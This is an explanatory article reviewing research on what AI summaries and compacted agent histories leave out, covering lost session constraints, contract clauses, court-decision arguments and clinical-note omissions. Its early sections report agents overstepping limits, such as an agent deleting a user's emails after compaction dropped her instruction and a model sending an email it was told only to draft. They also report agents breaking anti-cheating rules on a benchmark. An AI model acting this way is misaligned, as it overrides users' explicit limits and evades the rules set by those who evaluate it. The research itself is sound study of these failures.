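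Even when the model had the complete tool-use history, with the constraint still in the first message, it chose correctly only 65.1% of the time. Much of the failure in this test therefore came from the length of the history, and avoiding compaction would not have helped much.

Compaction accounted for more of the failures when Wang and colleagues let the model write its own reply or call a tool, which they did for six of the constraints. The model obeyed in 73.4% of cases with the complete history, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% with the constraint restated. One constraint required the model to draft emails and leave the sending to the user. When the user asked it after compaction to tell Sarah he would be late, the model sent the email itself.

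All of these constraints were invented, so the team also collected 126 real ones from GitHub, a site where programmers report faults and request changes. In one, a user told the agent to "just ignore the runtime errors" about sending tracing information. No compactor retained more than 28.6% of the real constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than in the other tests, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked.

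Losing these real constraints often didn't change the outcome. One method retained 0.8% of them, yet the model still chose the compliant action 80% of the time. Many of the constraints probably required what a sensible programmer would do anyway, or were already reflected in the work. Yue's instruction was riskier to lose, because an agent clearing out an inbox has no reason to wait unless told to.

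### Length, position, repetition and wording

Summaries keep fewer constraints as the history gets longer. In tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long and fell steadily as it approached 100,000. The summaries stayed nearly the same length, so more material had to fit into the same space. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but it would also mean compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues measured only one compaction at a time.

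A constraint's position also affects whether the summary keeps it. With gpt-oss-120b and the constraints heading, retention in tool-use sessions was 36% for a constraint in the first message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last message. Wang and colleagues think a constraint is more likely to be kept when it is close to the request to summarize, which comes at the very end. Halving the history supports this, because retention rose by 23 points for constraints at the start, where the distance shrank most, and by one point for those at the end. An instruction given before an agent reads several hundred emails is thus among the most likely to be lost.

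In the chats, repeating a constraint helped, but most of the improvement came in the first ten repetitions, and there was none after about 30.

Emphasis helps less. In tool-use sessions with the same compactor, a plainly worded constraint survived 24.4% of the time. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised that to 38.3%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36.3%. Using both gave 37.1%, so even emphasized constraints were lost more often than not.

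The kind of constraint also made some difference. Compactors most often dropped instructions about procedure, such as always searching the web before answering. They kept preferences between equally good options more often, but even the best compactor kept only 36% of those on average.

### Keeping the constraints on a separate list

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the general prompt telling the compactor to preserve every constraint. Retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, another open-weight model, but both models still dropped most constraints.

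Their own solution uses a small language model, instead of the compactor, to keep track of lasting instructions. The model checks each message from the user for these instructions as it arrives. It rewrites any it finds as one sentence, with a short quotation as evidence, and adds it to a list outside the conversation. The model also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret something like "do that going forward". After each compaction, the software attaches the list to the end of the summary.

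This extractor retained 93.7% of constraints in tool-use sessions, 95.1% in research tasks and 90.3% in chats. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the highest level possible in the test. Extraction took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens. The method probably works because it involves no trade-off between keeping constraints and keeping the state of the task, and because its input is the user's messages without the mass of tool output around them.

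The test suited the extractor, however, because the constraints in it began "For the rest of this session". The extractor is prompted to record an instruction only if it would clearly still apply several turns later, after an unrelated question, and to discard uncertain cases and instructions about the current task. Yue's instruction concerned one inbox and one job, so an extractor that followed its prompt closely might well have left it off the list.

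The list also only grows, so if a user forbids deletions and later approves them, the ban stays on it unless another part of the system removes it. Keeping an outdated ban is safer than dropping a current one, but an agent that keeps asking for permission it already has is still not following its instructions.

OpenClaw users can already apply the same idea manually. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes a memory file whose contents survive compaction. Yue had given her instruction in the chat, and the agent wrote it into the file only after deleting her emails.

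### Why good task scores can hide lost rules

Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open-weight models on a single compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested frontier models of early 2026 on long tasks with many compactions. In one task, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. The prompt sets three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

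Although the compaction prompt included a request for constraints "that should persist", the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules. An average of 1.93 were missing by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a dropped rule stays missing.

Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 and never dropped all three. When the software compacted at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run across the study's tasks and Opus about five. Late compactions therefore come disproportionately from the models that drop the most rules, which may explain part of the rise in the average from one dropped rule to two.

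None of this showed in the ProgramBench scores, which measure the share of tests that the finished program passes. GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly every rule, yet it scored about the same however early the software compacted its history. An agent that has forgotten where it was can open its files and recover most of what it needs for a good score. It can't recover the rules against cheating this way, because they exist only in the conversation. But it doesn't need them to finish the program, and breaking them may even make the tests easier to pass.

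Scores fall when a summary omits something the task requires. GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when a smaller model wrote its summaries.

The study also rescored the runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The original scores stayed level as the number of compactions rose, but the adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. This doesn't prove that compaction caused the violations, because longer runs have both more compactions and more opportunities to break a rule.

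In a more direct test, agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases (0.6%) where a summary had dropped it and in 3 of the 1,040 cases (0.3%) where a summary had kept it. With so few violations, chance could easily account for the difference. Compaction can't explain most of the cheating by Opus, since Opus broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of the 12 runs where it cheated.

The effect was much bigger in the inbox experiment, perhaps because the agent was sorting emails for deletion and the constraint was always relevant. A ban on internet use matters only when the agent would otherwise have gone online.

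The study also examined 44 recorded sessions of real work in which programmers directed a coding agent. A language model found 269 constraints that were still in force when compaction occurred. One model classified 19% of them as missing from the next summary, and another classified 24.5% as missing.

| Type of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
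| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as specifications of what to build. The exact ratio is uncertain because only 39 of the constraints concerned how to work, but the second judge found the same broad pattern. Unlike most specifications, an instruction to pause for review between stages leaves no trace in the code.

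The overall loss of 19% isn't directly comparable to the 83% that Wang and colleagues found, because the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the 269 constraints in the programmers' sessions specified what to build, and summaries rarely lose that kind of constraint. The programmers could also have given their instructions at any point in the session, whereas Wang and colleagues put theirs at the beginning, where they were most likely to be lost. The programmers' sessions are a better guide to ordinary use, while the controlled tests show how bad the loss can get.

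Half of the constraints the summary dropped never became relevant again. The agent violated seven of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 19% of those the summary kept. This difference could be due to chance.

### Emails, meetings and records requests

A model can miss items in a request even when nothing has been summarized, because the request contains so many. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that they rarely followed the very long ones perfectly. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites research that raised the number of rules in a prompt from 10 to 500. The strongest models coped up to a certain number and then declined sharply. These studies measure whether a model obeys an instruction rather than whether a summary conveys it, but the difference may not matter to a user whose request goes partly unanswered.

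Models seem to rarely skip items until the list gets very long. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many similar items at once. In 171 of 4,620 experiments, they handled the first few and left out the rest, almost always when there were 500 items or more. DeepSeek V3 and two versions of gpt-oss flagged the problem in fewer than 20% of their own cases. By contrast, *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes models that noted their answer might not cover the whole question but gave it anyway.

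There is little evidence about ordinary emails. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) presents a tool that turns a sender's requirements into questions for the recipient and drafts a reply from the answers. Its prompt instructs the model to write the questions "without omission". This design is sensible because the recipient sees each point separately before anyone condenses them. But the instruction doesn't establish how often the model follows it, as the compaction prompts show.

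Research on meetings is more developed but mostly doesn't measure omissions. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), researchers at the meeting software company Otter.ai, generated *OSynth*, a collection of 570 hours of artificial meetings for which they knew every task and who had agreed to do it. A system built on OpenAI models named the right person for 48.5% of the action items it listed, and for 69% when it had access to emails, slides and voice samples. The score covers only the items the system listed, so leaving a task out doesn't lower it.

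Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied omissions more directly in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*. Their method extracts facts from the transcript and scores their importance, then builds the summary from them. Like the constraint extractor, it separates finding information from condensing it. It reduced both omission and hallucination by two points on a five-point scale. Such ratings are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure how many of a particular person's tasks are missing from the minutes.

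There seems to be no published omission rate for AI summaries of public records requests. Such a request might ask for all emails and text messages about a bridge contract between January and March, including drafts but excluding anything already published. Each part changes what staff have to search for, and the legal deadline runs while they search. If they work from a summary that reads "emails about the bridge contract", nobody will look for the text messages, and the requester may assume the reply is complete.

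## What do summaries lose from contracts and court decisions?

AI systems find most of the clauses in a contract but often omit the conditions and exceptions attached to them. In court decisions, they report the outcome more reliably than the reasons for it, and they tend to leave out the terms of a settlement. Most of the contract figures come from extraction tests, in which a model must find and return particular clauses, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. For court decisions, researchers have scored actual summaries.

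A summary can omit a clause entirely, or it can include the clause but leave out a condition, such as the requirement that the landlord consent to subletting. A reader is less likely to notice a missing condition, because the summary still gives her an answer that looks complete.

### Clauses that the model doesn't find

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on 102 contracts from CUAD, a collection of real commercial agreements in which law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, had marked 41 types of clause. Each model received a whole contract and a question, such as how much notice a party must give to stop a renewal. It had to return the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". For about 30% of the 4,128 questions, the contract contained a relevant clause.

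The rate of wrong "no related clause" answers ranged from 0% to 30.6% across models. Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether this is a share of all questions or only of those with a clause to find, but it must be the latter. As a share of all questions, 30.6% would mean the worst model missed practically every clause in the test, which its other scores rule out.

The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that rarely answered "no related clause" even when that was correct. Its accuracy scores imply that it returned some text for more than four in five of the questions where the contract had no such clause. The 30.6% comes from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B that developers compressed to run on cheaper hardware. The uncompressed version missed 24.8%, or 11.0% when it could reason before answering.

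Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the whole passage that the annotators had marked. They report two accuracy scores, F1 and F2, which combine precision (the share of returned clauses that were right) and recall (the share of marked clauses returned whole) in different proportions. Together the two scores determine the recall:

recall = 3 ÷ (5 ÷ F2 − 2 ÷ F1)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which imply a recall of 0.69. In the other 31% or so of cases where a relevant clause existed, the model either wrongly answered "no related clause" or returned something, but not the complete clause.

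| Model | Returned the whole clause | Returned something else | Answered "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 23% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 34% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 35% | 34% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31% | 69% | 0% |

The third column includes any answers that lost a condition, but it also includes answers that quoted the wrong passage or left out a few harmless words, so it overstates the legal damage. Still, for every commercial model in the table, it is several times larger than the rate of missed clauses in the last column. A buyer who chose a model by that rate would be judging it on the less common kind of error.

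Average scores also obscure poor performance on rare clauses. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 for the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. A company that doesn't know about the notice requirement can be bound for another term.

In early 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four commercial legal tools with a group of lawyers, and one missed clause drew particular attention in the legal technology business. Waisberg, in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, pointed out that Harvey, Vincent AI and Oliver had missed a most-favoured-customer clause, which promises one customer terms at least as good as anyone else's. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and the human lawyer found it. The clause required the supplier to give its client access to staff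 "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". Such a clause can bind a company that later buys the supplier, so lawyers look for it before an acquisition.

Waisberg runs a competing company, Zuva, and reports that its software found the clause every time. He concedes that this was one question about one document. His own trials with GPT-4o suggest how the miss may have happened. The model twice answered that the agreement had no such clause. Later the same day it quoted the sentence but still concluded that there was no explicit most-favoured-customer clause, because the contract didn't use that label. The classification is debatable, since the clause concerns access to staff and doesn't mention price, but the clause clearly gives the client a right to equal treatment, which the earlier answers left out.

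### Clauses that lose their conditions

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, measured both kinds of failure on all 510 CUAD contracts. They ran four models three times each, which produced 249,252 decisions about whether a clause was present and what it contained. They asked the models for every passage with operative meaning, including exceptions, carve-outs, conditions, notice periods and cross-references, and told them to scan the contract again before finishing.

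| Model | Missed clauses | Reported clauses that weren't there | Content errors, obligations | Content errors, dates and durations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 67.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 69.1% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 64.8% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 73.6% | 35.1% |

The first column is a share of the clauses in the contracts, and the second is a share of the clauses that the contracts lacked. The last two columns cover only clauses that the model correctly found. The models found between 82% and 95.5% of the clauses in the contracts, but when they returned an obligation, its content failed the test about two times in three.

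The first two columns show that models reporting fewer non-existent clauses missed more real ones. Llama reported the fewest non-existent clauses and missed the most real ones. It missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts, such as caps on liability, and returned the right content for fewer than one in eight of these clauses. A model that reports few non-existent clauses can therefore look accurate overall while leaving out the figures that limit a company's losses.

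"Obligations" here covers 27 clause types, including non-compete agreements and insurance requirements. Averaged over the four models, content error rates ranged from 43% for the right to end a contract without cause to 89% for services a party still owes after the contract ends, all higher than the rate for dates.

### How strict was the test?

These error rates depend on an unusually demanding standard. A single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the passage the annotators marked. It could accept the answer only if the parties, duties, amounts, dates, negations, exceptions and conditions all matched, so one mismatch meant that the whole clause failed.

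Such a rule penalizes clauses with many elements. Suppose a model conveys each element correctly 85% of the time, and errors are independent. A date clause with two elements will contain an error 28% of the time (1 − 0.85²), and an obligation with six elements will contain one 62% of the time (1 − 0.85⁶). These are close to the measured rates for dates and obligations. Models may therefore convey each part of an obligation as accurately as each part of a date. The person bound by the clause still needs all six parts, but the measured rates don't mean that two-thirds of each obligation is lost.

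The judge's prompt also left out the contract and contained only the name of the clause, the model's answer and the annotators' passage. If a model copied a genuine proviso from the next sentence, which the annotators hadn't marked, the judge couldn't check that the proviso was real, and its instructions required it to fail the answer.

Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge that they didn't compare the judge's decisions with those of legal experts. The share of obligations with a legally important error is probably lower than 65% to 74%, but the study doesn't show by how much. The comparison between clause types is more reliable, because the same order (obligations and amounts worst, dates best) appeared in all four models.

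### Equal totals, opposite errors

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same overall rate of content errors, 51.8% and 52.1% of the clauses they found. To see whether they made the same kind of mistake, Yadav and Gurugubelli had the judge label each one. Two of the labels have a direction: "missing condition", where the answer omits a qualification, and "extra condition", where it adds one. The Risk Direction Index is the difference between them:

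index = (% of errors that add a condition − % of errors that omit one) ÷ 100

The index is positive if a model adds conditions more often than it drops them, and negative if the reverse is true. For GPT-5.2, 21.0% of the errors added a condition and about 4.9% omitted one, so the index is (21.0 − 4.9) ÷ 100 = +0.161. For Qwen3-32B, about 3.5% added a condition and 23.7% omitted one, so the index is −0.202.

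The difference is easier to see in numbers of clauses.

| Per 1,000 clauses found | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Content errors of any kind | 518 | 521 |
| Condition omitted | 25 | 123 |
| Condition added | 109 | 18 |

For the subletting clause, Qwen's typical directional error would be to leave out the landlord's consent, while GPT-5.2's would be to add a requirement, such as that the tenant must first have paid all her rent. Qwen's summaries would omit about five times as many conditions as GPT-5.2's, although the two models' totals are nearly identical.

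Yadav and Gurugubelli consider the positive index safer for work where a missed duty creates liability, because a reviewer can see an added condition and reject it. That seems right if someone checks the output against the contract. But a tenant who reads only the summary can't tell that an added condition about her rent isn't in the lease.

The index has two weaknesses as a measure of omissions. It leaves out errors that the judge labelled "scope", which made up between 62% and 71% of the total. Many of these may also be omissions. Yadav and Gurugubelli's example of a dangerous loss is a non-compete clause that no longer includes the words "within 50 miles", which limit its scope. The index also subtracts one kind of error from the other, so a model that adds and drops conditions equally often scores zero, no matter how many it drops. We therefore can't tell from Gemini 3 Flash's index of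 −0.024 how many conditions it lost.

As already described, the judge did not have the contract, so some of the "extra conditions" it found in GPT-5.2's answers may be real provisos that the annotators left out. If so, GPT-5.2 would be more complete than its score suggests, but the gap between the two models in lost conditions would remain.

### Having models debate the answer

Yadav and Gurugubelli then tried to repair the errors by assigning a model several roles in a debate. They used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly cheap open-weight model, on 120 of the contracts. After the model extracted the clauses, a "skeptic" challenged each one with questions suited to its type. For an obligation, the questions were whether the answer kept the exact verb (shall, must or may) and whether it left out any condition, exception or limit on scope. A "supporter" defended the answer with exact quotations, and other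 roles searched the contract independently and made the final decision.

The debate reduced the number of non-existent clauses by 45%, from 524 to 287. The number of clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. The share of missed clauses fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%.

A debate can show that a clause doesn't exist, because no one can quote it. Recovering a lost exception is harder, because the skeptic has to notice that something is missing, and the skeptic was the same underlying model that had left the exception out. There was also very little debate, since the skeptic and the supporter agreed in 99.94% of cases and 88% of the discussions ended after one round.

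The index for obligations moved towards zero, from −0.078 to −0.014, which Yadav and Gurugubelli count as a correction of the model's tendency to omit. Since the total number of content errors hardly changed, this looks more like a change in the kind of error than a reduction. One run with one model isn't enough to be sure, and a skeptic built on a different model might do better.

### From extraction to summaries

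Extraction is easier than summarizing in one respect, because the question names the clause and the answer can be as long as necessary. A model that drops an exception under those conditions seems unlikely to include it in a 200-word summary. Extraction is harder in another respect, because the test is strict. A summary that omits a clause's minor details can still tell the reader what she must do, but it would fail that test. These differences have opposite effects, so 65% to 74% is not a reliable estimate of the omission rate of contract summaries.

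LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark* (2025) reports that all the tools in the summarization task of Vals AI's evaluation scored higher than the lawyers, and that CoCounsel came first with 77.2%. Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) gives 72.1% for Harvey and 50.3% for the lawyers. Vals AI scored Vincent AI at 58.9%.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) explains that these percentages measure performance against criteria that Vals set in advance for each task. They don't separate omissions from other faults, so the 23 points the best tool missed aren't an omission rate. LawNext reports that the lawyers didn't know they were in a study and received the work as ordinary client requests. They may have scored low partly because they wrote what a busy client wants to read, while the scoring rewarded covering more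 of the listed points. Still, the result is a reason to question the assumption that a person's summary of a legal document would be more complete than an AI tool's.

The extraction tests treat a clause as equally important to both sides, although Sancheti and colleagues had already ranked lease sentences separately for tenants and landlords in 2022.

There are good examples of omissions for privacy policies, but few measurements. In another question about IEEE's policy, Dewri asked GPT-4o what information the association might share with third parties. The answer described the kinds of companies involved and the limits on their use of the data, but it barely mentioned what the data was. The policy lists items such as credit card details, usage statistics and conference registrations. When Dewri told the model to read each paragraph carefully and list the items, it included more of them,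 though still not all.

Dewri also asked whether a user could opt out of data collection. GPT-4o answered yes and pointed to the account page and the unsubscribe link. The policy lets users correct their data and stop receiving messages, but it doesn't mention opting out of collection. The model left out the limits of a right and so made it seem much broader than it was.

Dewri classifies leaving out particular data types as "missing specifics" and inflating a right as "overstatement", which can also happen when a model drops an exception. Both errors leave users thinking they have more privacy than the policy gives them. Summarizing terms of service probably carries the same risks, since they also rely on conditional wording and references to other documents. But Dewri tested one model on one policy and chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so they show what can go wrong but not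 how often.

### Arguments spread thinly through a judgment

A court decision can run to tens of thousands of words, but only a small fraction of them explain what the court decided and why. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) studied 1,049 Canadian decisions in which experts had marked the sentences that state the issues before the court, its conclusions, and its reasons for them. These sentences made up 7.7% of the decisions but 66.5% of the expert-written summaries. A summarizer therefore has to pick out a small part of the text.

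Eight fairly small open-weight models summarized each decision in about as many words as the expert had used. GPT-4o then broke every important argument into single facts, and another language model labelled each fact as supported by the summary, missing from it or misstated. An argument's coverage is the share of its facts that the summary supports, and the summary's score is its average coverage over all arguments.

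The score averages across arguments, so a short argument counts as much as a long one. If a summary includes three of the four facts in one argument and neither of the two in another, it keeps half of the facts but scores (0.75 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.375. This weighting suits legal text fairly well, because losing a whole argument is usually worse than losing the same number of details from several arguments.

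The best models scored about 0.73 and the weakest about 0.54. Depending on the model, the summaries omitted 28% to 47% of the facts and misstated only 3% to 6%.

The experts' own summaries scored 0.98, but this isn't a fair measure of how far the models fall behind, because the list of important arguments seems to come from those same summaries. Like any score based on a human answer key, it also can't measure what the experts left out. On 87 summaries that two legal experts had rated, the score's correlation with their ratings was only 0.59, compared with 0.54 for a simple count of shared words.

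Elaraby and Litman attribute much of the loss to how sparse the arguments are in court decisions. They compared the decisions with 40 scientific articles, in which 74% of the text contained some part of an argument. The best model scored about 0.80 on the articles, close to the 0.81 to 0.84 that human summaries scored. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets also differ in subject and in how the important sentences were chosen. The models also had more room, because the target length for each article's summary was that of the longest human summary.

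The position of the important arguments had a smaller effect. The models took most of their material from the beginning and end of a decision, and their scores were lower when the average position of those arguments was later. But the correlations were only −0.14 to −0.21, so average position accounts for less than 5% of the variation in scores.

Models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman compared sentences of similar length and position. Someone who reads such a summary will probably learn who won, but is less likely to learn the principle that determines whether the ruling applies to her own case. In one of the decisions, the court found the plaintiff 90% at fault for a car accident, a figure that another driver can't use without the facts that led to it.

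Newer models have reduced the loss somewhat. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at 0.742 and Qwen3-14B at 0.738 on the same decisions, with summaries of about 250 words. On average, about a quarter of each important argument was still missing or wrong.

In the same study, small models also learned to omit fewer facts. A larger "teacher" model wrote summaries of up to 1,000 other decisions, and the researchers trained smaller models to reproduce them. For Qwen3 8B, the share of missing facts fell from 30.0% to 17.4%, and the share of misstated facts fell from 11.9% to 9.1%. The trained model scored higher than its teacher. Ten examples were enough for most of the improvement.

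Training on summaries by experts worked much worse. It lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 0.66 to 0.53, perhaps because the experts' writing was too different from what the model already produced. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, missing facts fell from 55.9% to 31.3%, but misstated facts rose from 10.2% to 12.2%. Elaraby and colleagues tested only one family of student models on one collection of decisions. Their score also treats all facts as equally important, so a model could improve its score without recovering the conditions that matter most.

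### Settlements at the end of the file

Lawyers often have to summarize a whole case, including its complaint, motions, orders and any settlement. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 American civil rights cases, most of them filed in 2025. The case files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Experts had summarized the same cases for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website.

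The scoring method, GAVEL-Ref, uses a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties, the remedies the plaintiff wants and the terms of any settlement. For each item, a language model extracts the details from the expert's summary and the machine's, then compares the two lists. Recall is the share of the expert's details that the machine included, and precision is the share of the machine's details that match the expert's.

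Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, with a recall of 55.3% and a precision of 66.6%. Its summaries lacked nearly half of the details in the experts' versions, even though the prompt defined all 26 items. Ten of the 12 models had a precision at least ten points above their recall. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit more than they invent. The actual imbalance may be larger, because precision also falls when a model includes a true detail that the expert left out.

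The summaries captured simple facts best. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. It scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for the three items about settlements. Settlement terms can be the most important part of a case for the people bound by them, since they set out who must pay or change what, and for how long.

Those low scores are based on only eight of the 100 cases, because the rest had no settlement terms. A plausible reason for the scores is that a settlement usually appears only near the end of a case file and, like an exception in a contract, is seldom repeated, while the parties' names appear throughout.

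Summaries also got worse as the files got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist score fell by about 10% between the shortest and longest cases, even though all of them fit within its input limit. When a file was too long for one of the other models, Dou and colleagues cut text from the end of every document in it, so some of the information missing from those summaries was in text the model never received.

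To test whether models could recover the missing details, the researchers had them read each case in 16,000-token sections and update the checklist after each one. Average recall was 28 points higher than in the five best models' summaries, and recall of settlements was 37 points higher. This suggests that models can often find a settlement when asked to look for it.

The comparison favors the checklist, though, because a list can be as long as it needs to be. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words and most of the commercial models only 500 to 800, so some of the omissions may simply reflect shorter summaries. When a model read the file in sections, a wrong detail entered early tended to stay on the list, and this method was less accurate overall than having a model read the whole file at once.

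The measurement is imperfect because the scoring model can overlook a detail that is in the summary and count it as an omission. When people and models listed the checklist details in the same summaries, the best open-weight model's lists scored only 69 out of 100 against the human ones. Such errors can't easily explain the large gap between filing dates and settlements, but they may account for small differences between models.

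### Recognizing an incomplete summary

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests whether a model can tell that a summary is incomplete. In the summarization task, each model receives the full text of a court decision and a ready-made summary, and answers whether the summary is true or false. The models don't write any summaries themselves. To create the omission items, the research team removed legally essential elements from correct answers. Three Korean attorneys then reviewed the items and their labels.

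Thirteen models took the test, which also covered finding precedents, identifying legal issues and analysing evidence. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall result, scored 0.933 out of 1 on items with invented content and 0.533 on items with omissions. Across all the models, omissions had the lowest average score of the eight risks tested, at 0.450. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half of the statements were true.

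These omission scores combine all four tasks, including the search for precedents, which had the worst results, so they don't measure performance on summaries alone. The form of the question may also have lowered the scores. A summary can omit an essential reason and still contain only correct sentences, so "true" is a defensible answer to the question the models were given. The models could also write at most 64 tokens, which left little room to compare a summary with a long judgment point by point.

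In one example, the Supreme Court of Korea had held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the mental capacity to make it. A summary reported this conclusion correctly, and Qwen3.5-9B judged it to be true. But the summary left out the evidence that the party lacked capacity, the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view, and the point that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid. A lawyer with a similar client would learn from the summary that such a contract can be void, but not what she would have to prove.

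## What do AI-written clinical notes leave out?

AI-written clinical notes leave out allergies, symptoms, examination findings, diagnoses and parts of the treatment plan. Most studies have found more omissions than hallucinations. Published figures range from omissions in 15% of notes to an average of nearly four omissions per note. In most direct comparisons, clinicians also left things out, but less than the AI did.

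Other people act on a clinical note. A pharmacist checks the allergies before dispensing a drug, a nurse follows the orders, and a family doctor arranges the tests the hospital asked for. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) describes the discharge summary as the main way hospitals pass this information to family doctors, nursing facilities and, increasingly, patients. If the patient later complains or sues, the note is often the best surviving evidence of what the doctor found and advised.

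The consequences of an omission depend on whether the AI writes from a conversation or from existing documents. An ambient scribe drafts a note from what people say during a visit. If no one keeps the recording, a detail missing from the note may survive only in the memories of the people who were there. A chart summary condenses notes already on file, so a detail it omits is still in the chart, but a doctor who reads only the summary won't see it.

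### Three scribes and 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. None of the consultations involved a real patient. The team took 102 from public collections of staged consultations and wrote the other 40. Of the 565 resulting notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one error that the team confirmed on checking.

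Those checks removed most of the suspected errors.

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| A language model searches every note 12 times | 13,678 suspected errors |
| The same model drops those it considers unimportant | 5,898 |
| Two models from different developers try to refute each one | 618 findings |
| Another model pass groups repeats of the same error | About 265 distinct errors |

Eleven of the searches were each for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth was for anything else. The two reviewing models read the full transcript and note, and were told to reject a suspected error if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

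The searches overlapped, so one mistake could produce several of the 618 findings. Grouping findings that a single correction would fix gives 265 errors, while grouping them by similar descriptions gives between 352 and 529, so the number of distinct errors is uncertain. The repeats don't affect the 31.3% figure, which is a percentage of notes.

The largest group, with 111 findings or about 47 distinct errors, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription but not the patient's allergy status. In another, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Some errors in this group were not omissions. One patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the note stated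 that the patient was allergic to aspirin. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

In 22 consultations, one AI scribe recorded the doctor's advice but left out the probable diagnosis behind it, which the doctor had told the patient. Other notes left out an instruction to stay off work. In one consultation, the doctor named sudden weight gain as a reason to get in touch urgently, but the note put it with the instructions for booking a routine appointment. A nurse reading that note would not know that the weight gain was urgent.

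The share of notes with an error depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are, and these reviewers were very strict. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked 33 of the findings the models had kept and agreed with 32. They also checked 13 that the models had rejected and judged all 13 to be real errors. The true number of errors is therefore probably higher than the models' count, but the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 findings they checked, which makes them a weak check on the models.

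The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. They often invented a name, a sex or a date, which a scribe connected to the hospital's records might not need to guess. Without these invented details, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The rate was 21% for one scribe and 40% and 42% for the other two, but this isn't a fair ranking because the scribe with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the others received audio recordings. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools and so benefits if buyers believe scribes need independent testing. They did not test a product of their own, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings, though not the scribes' notes.

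### What the percentages are shares of

The most widely quoted figures come from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of staged consultations and recruited 50 doctors to check them sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The study reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.

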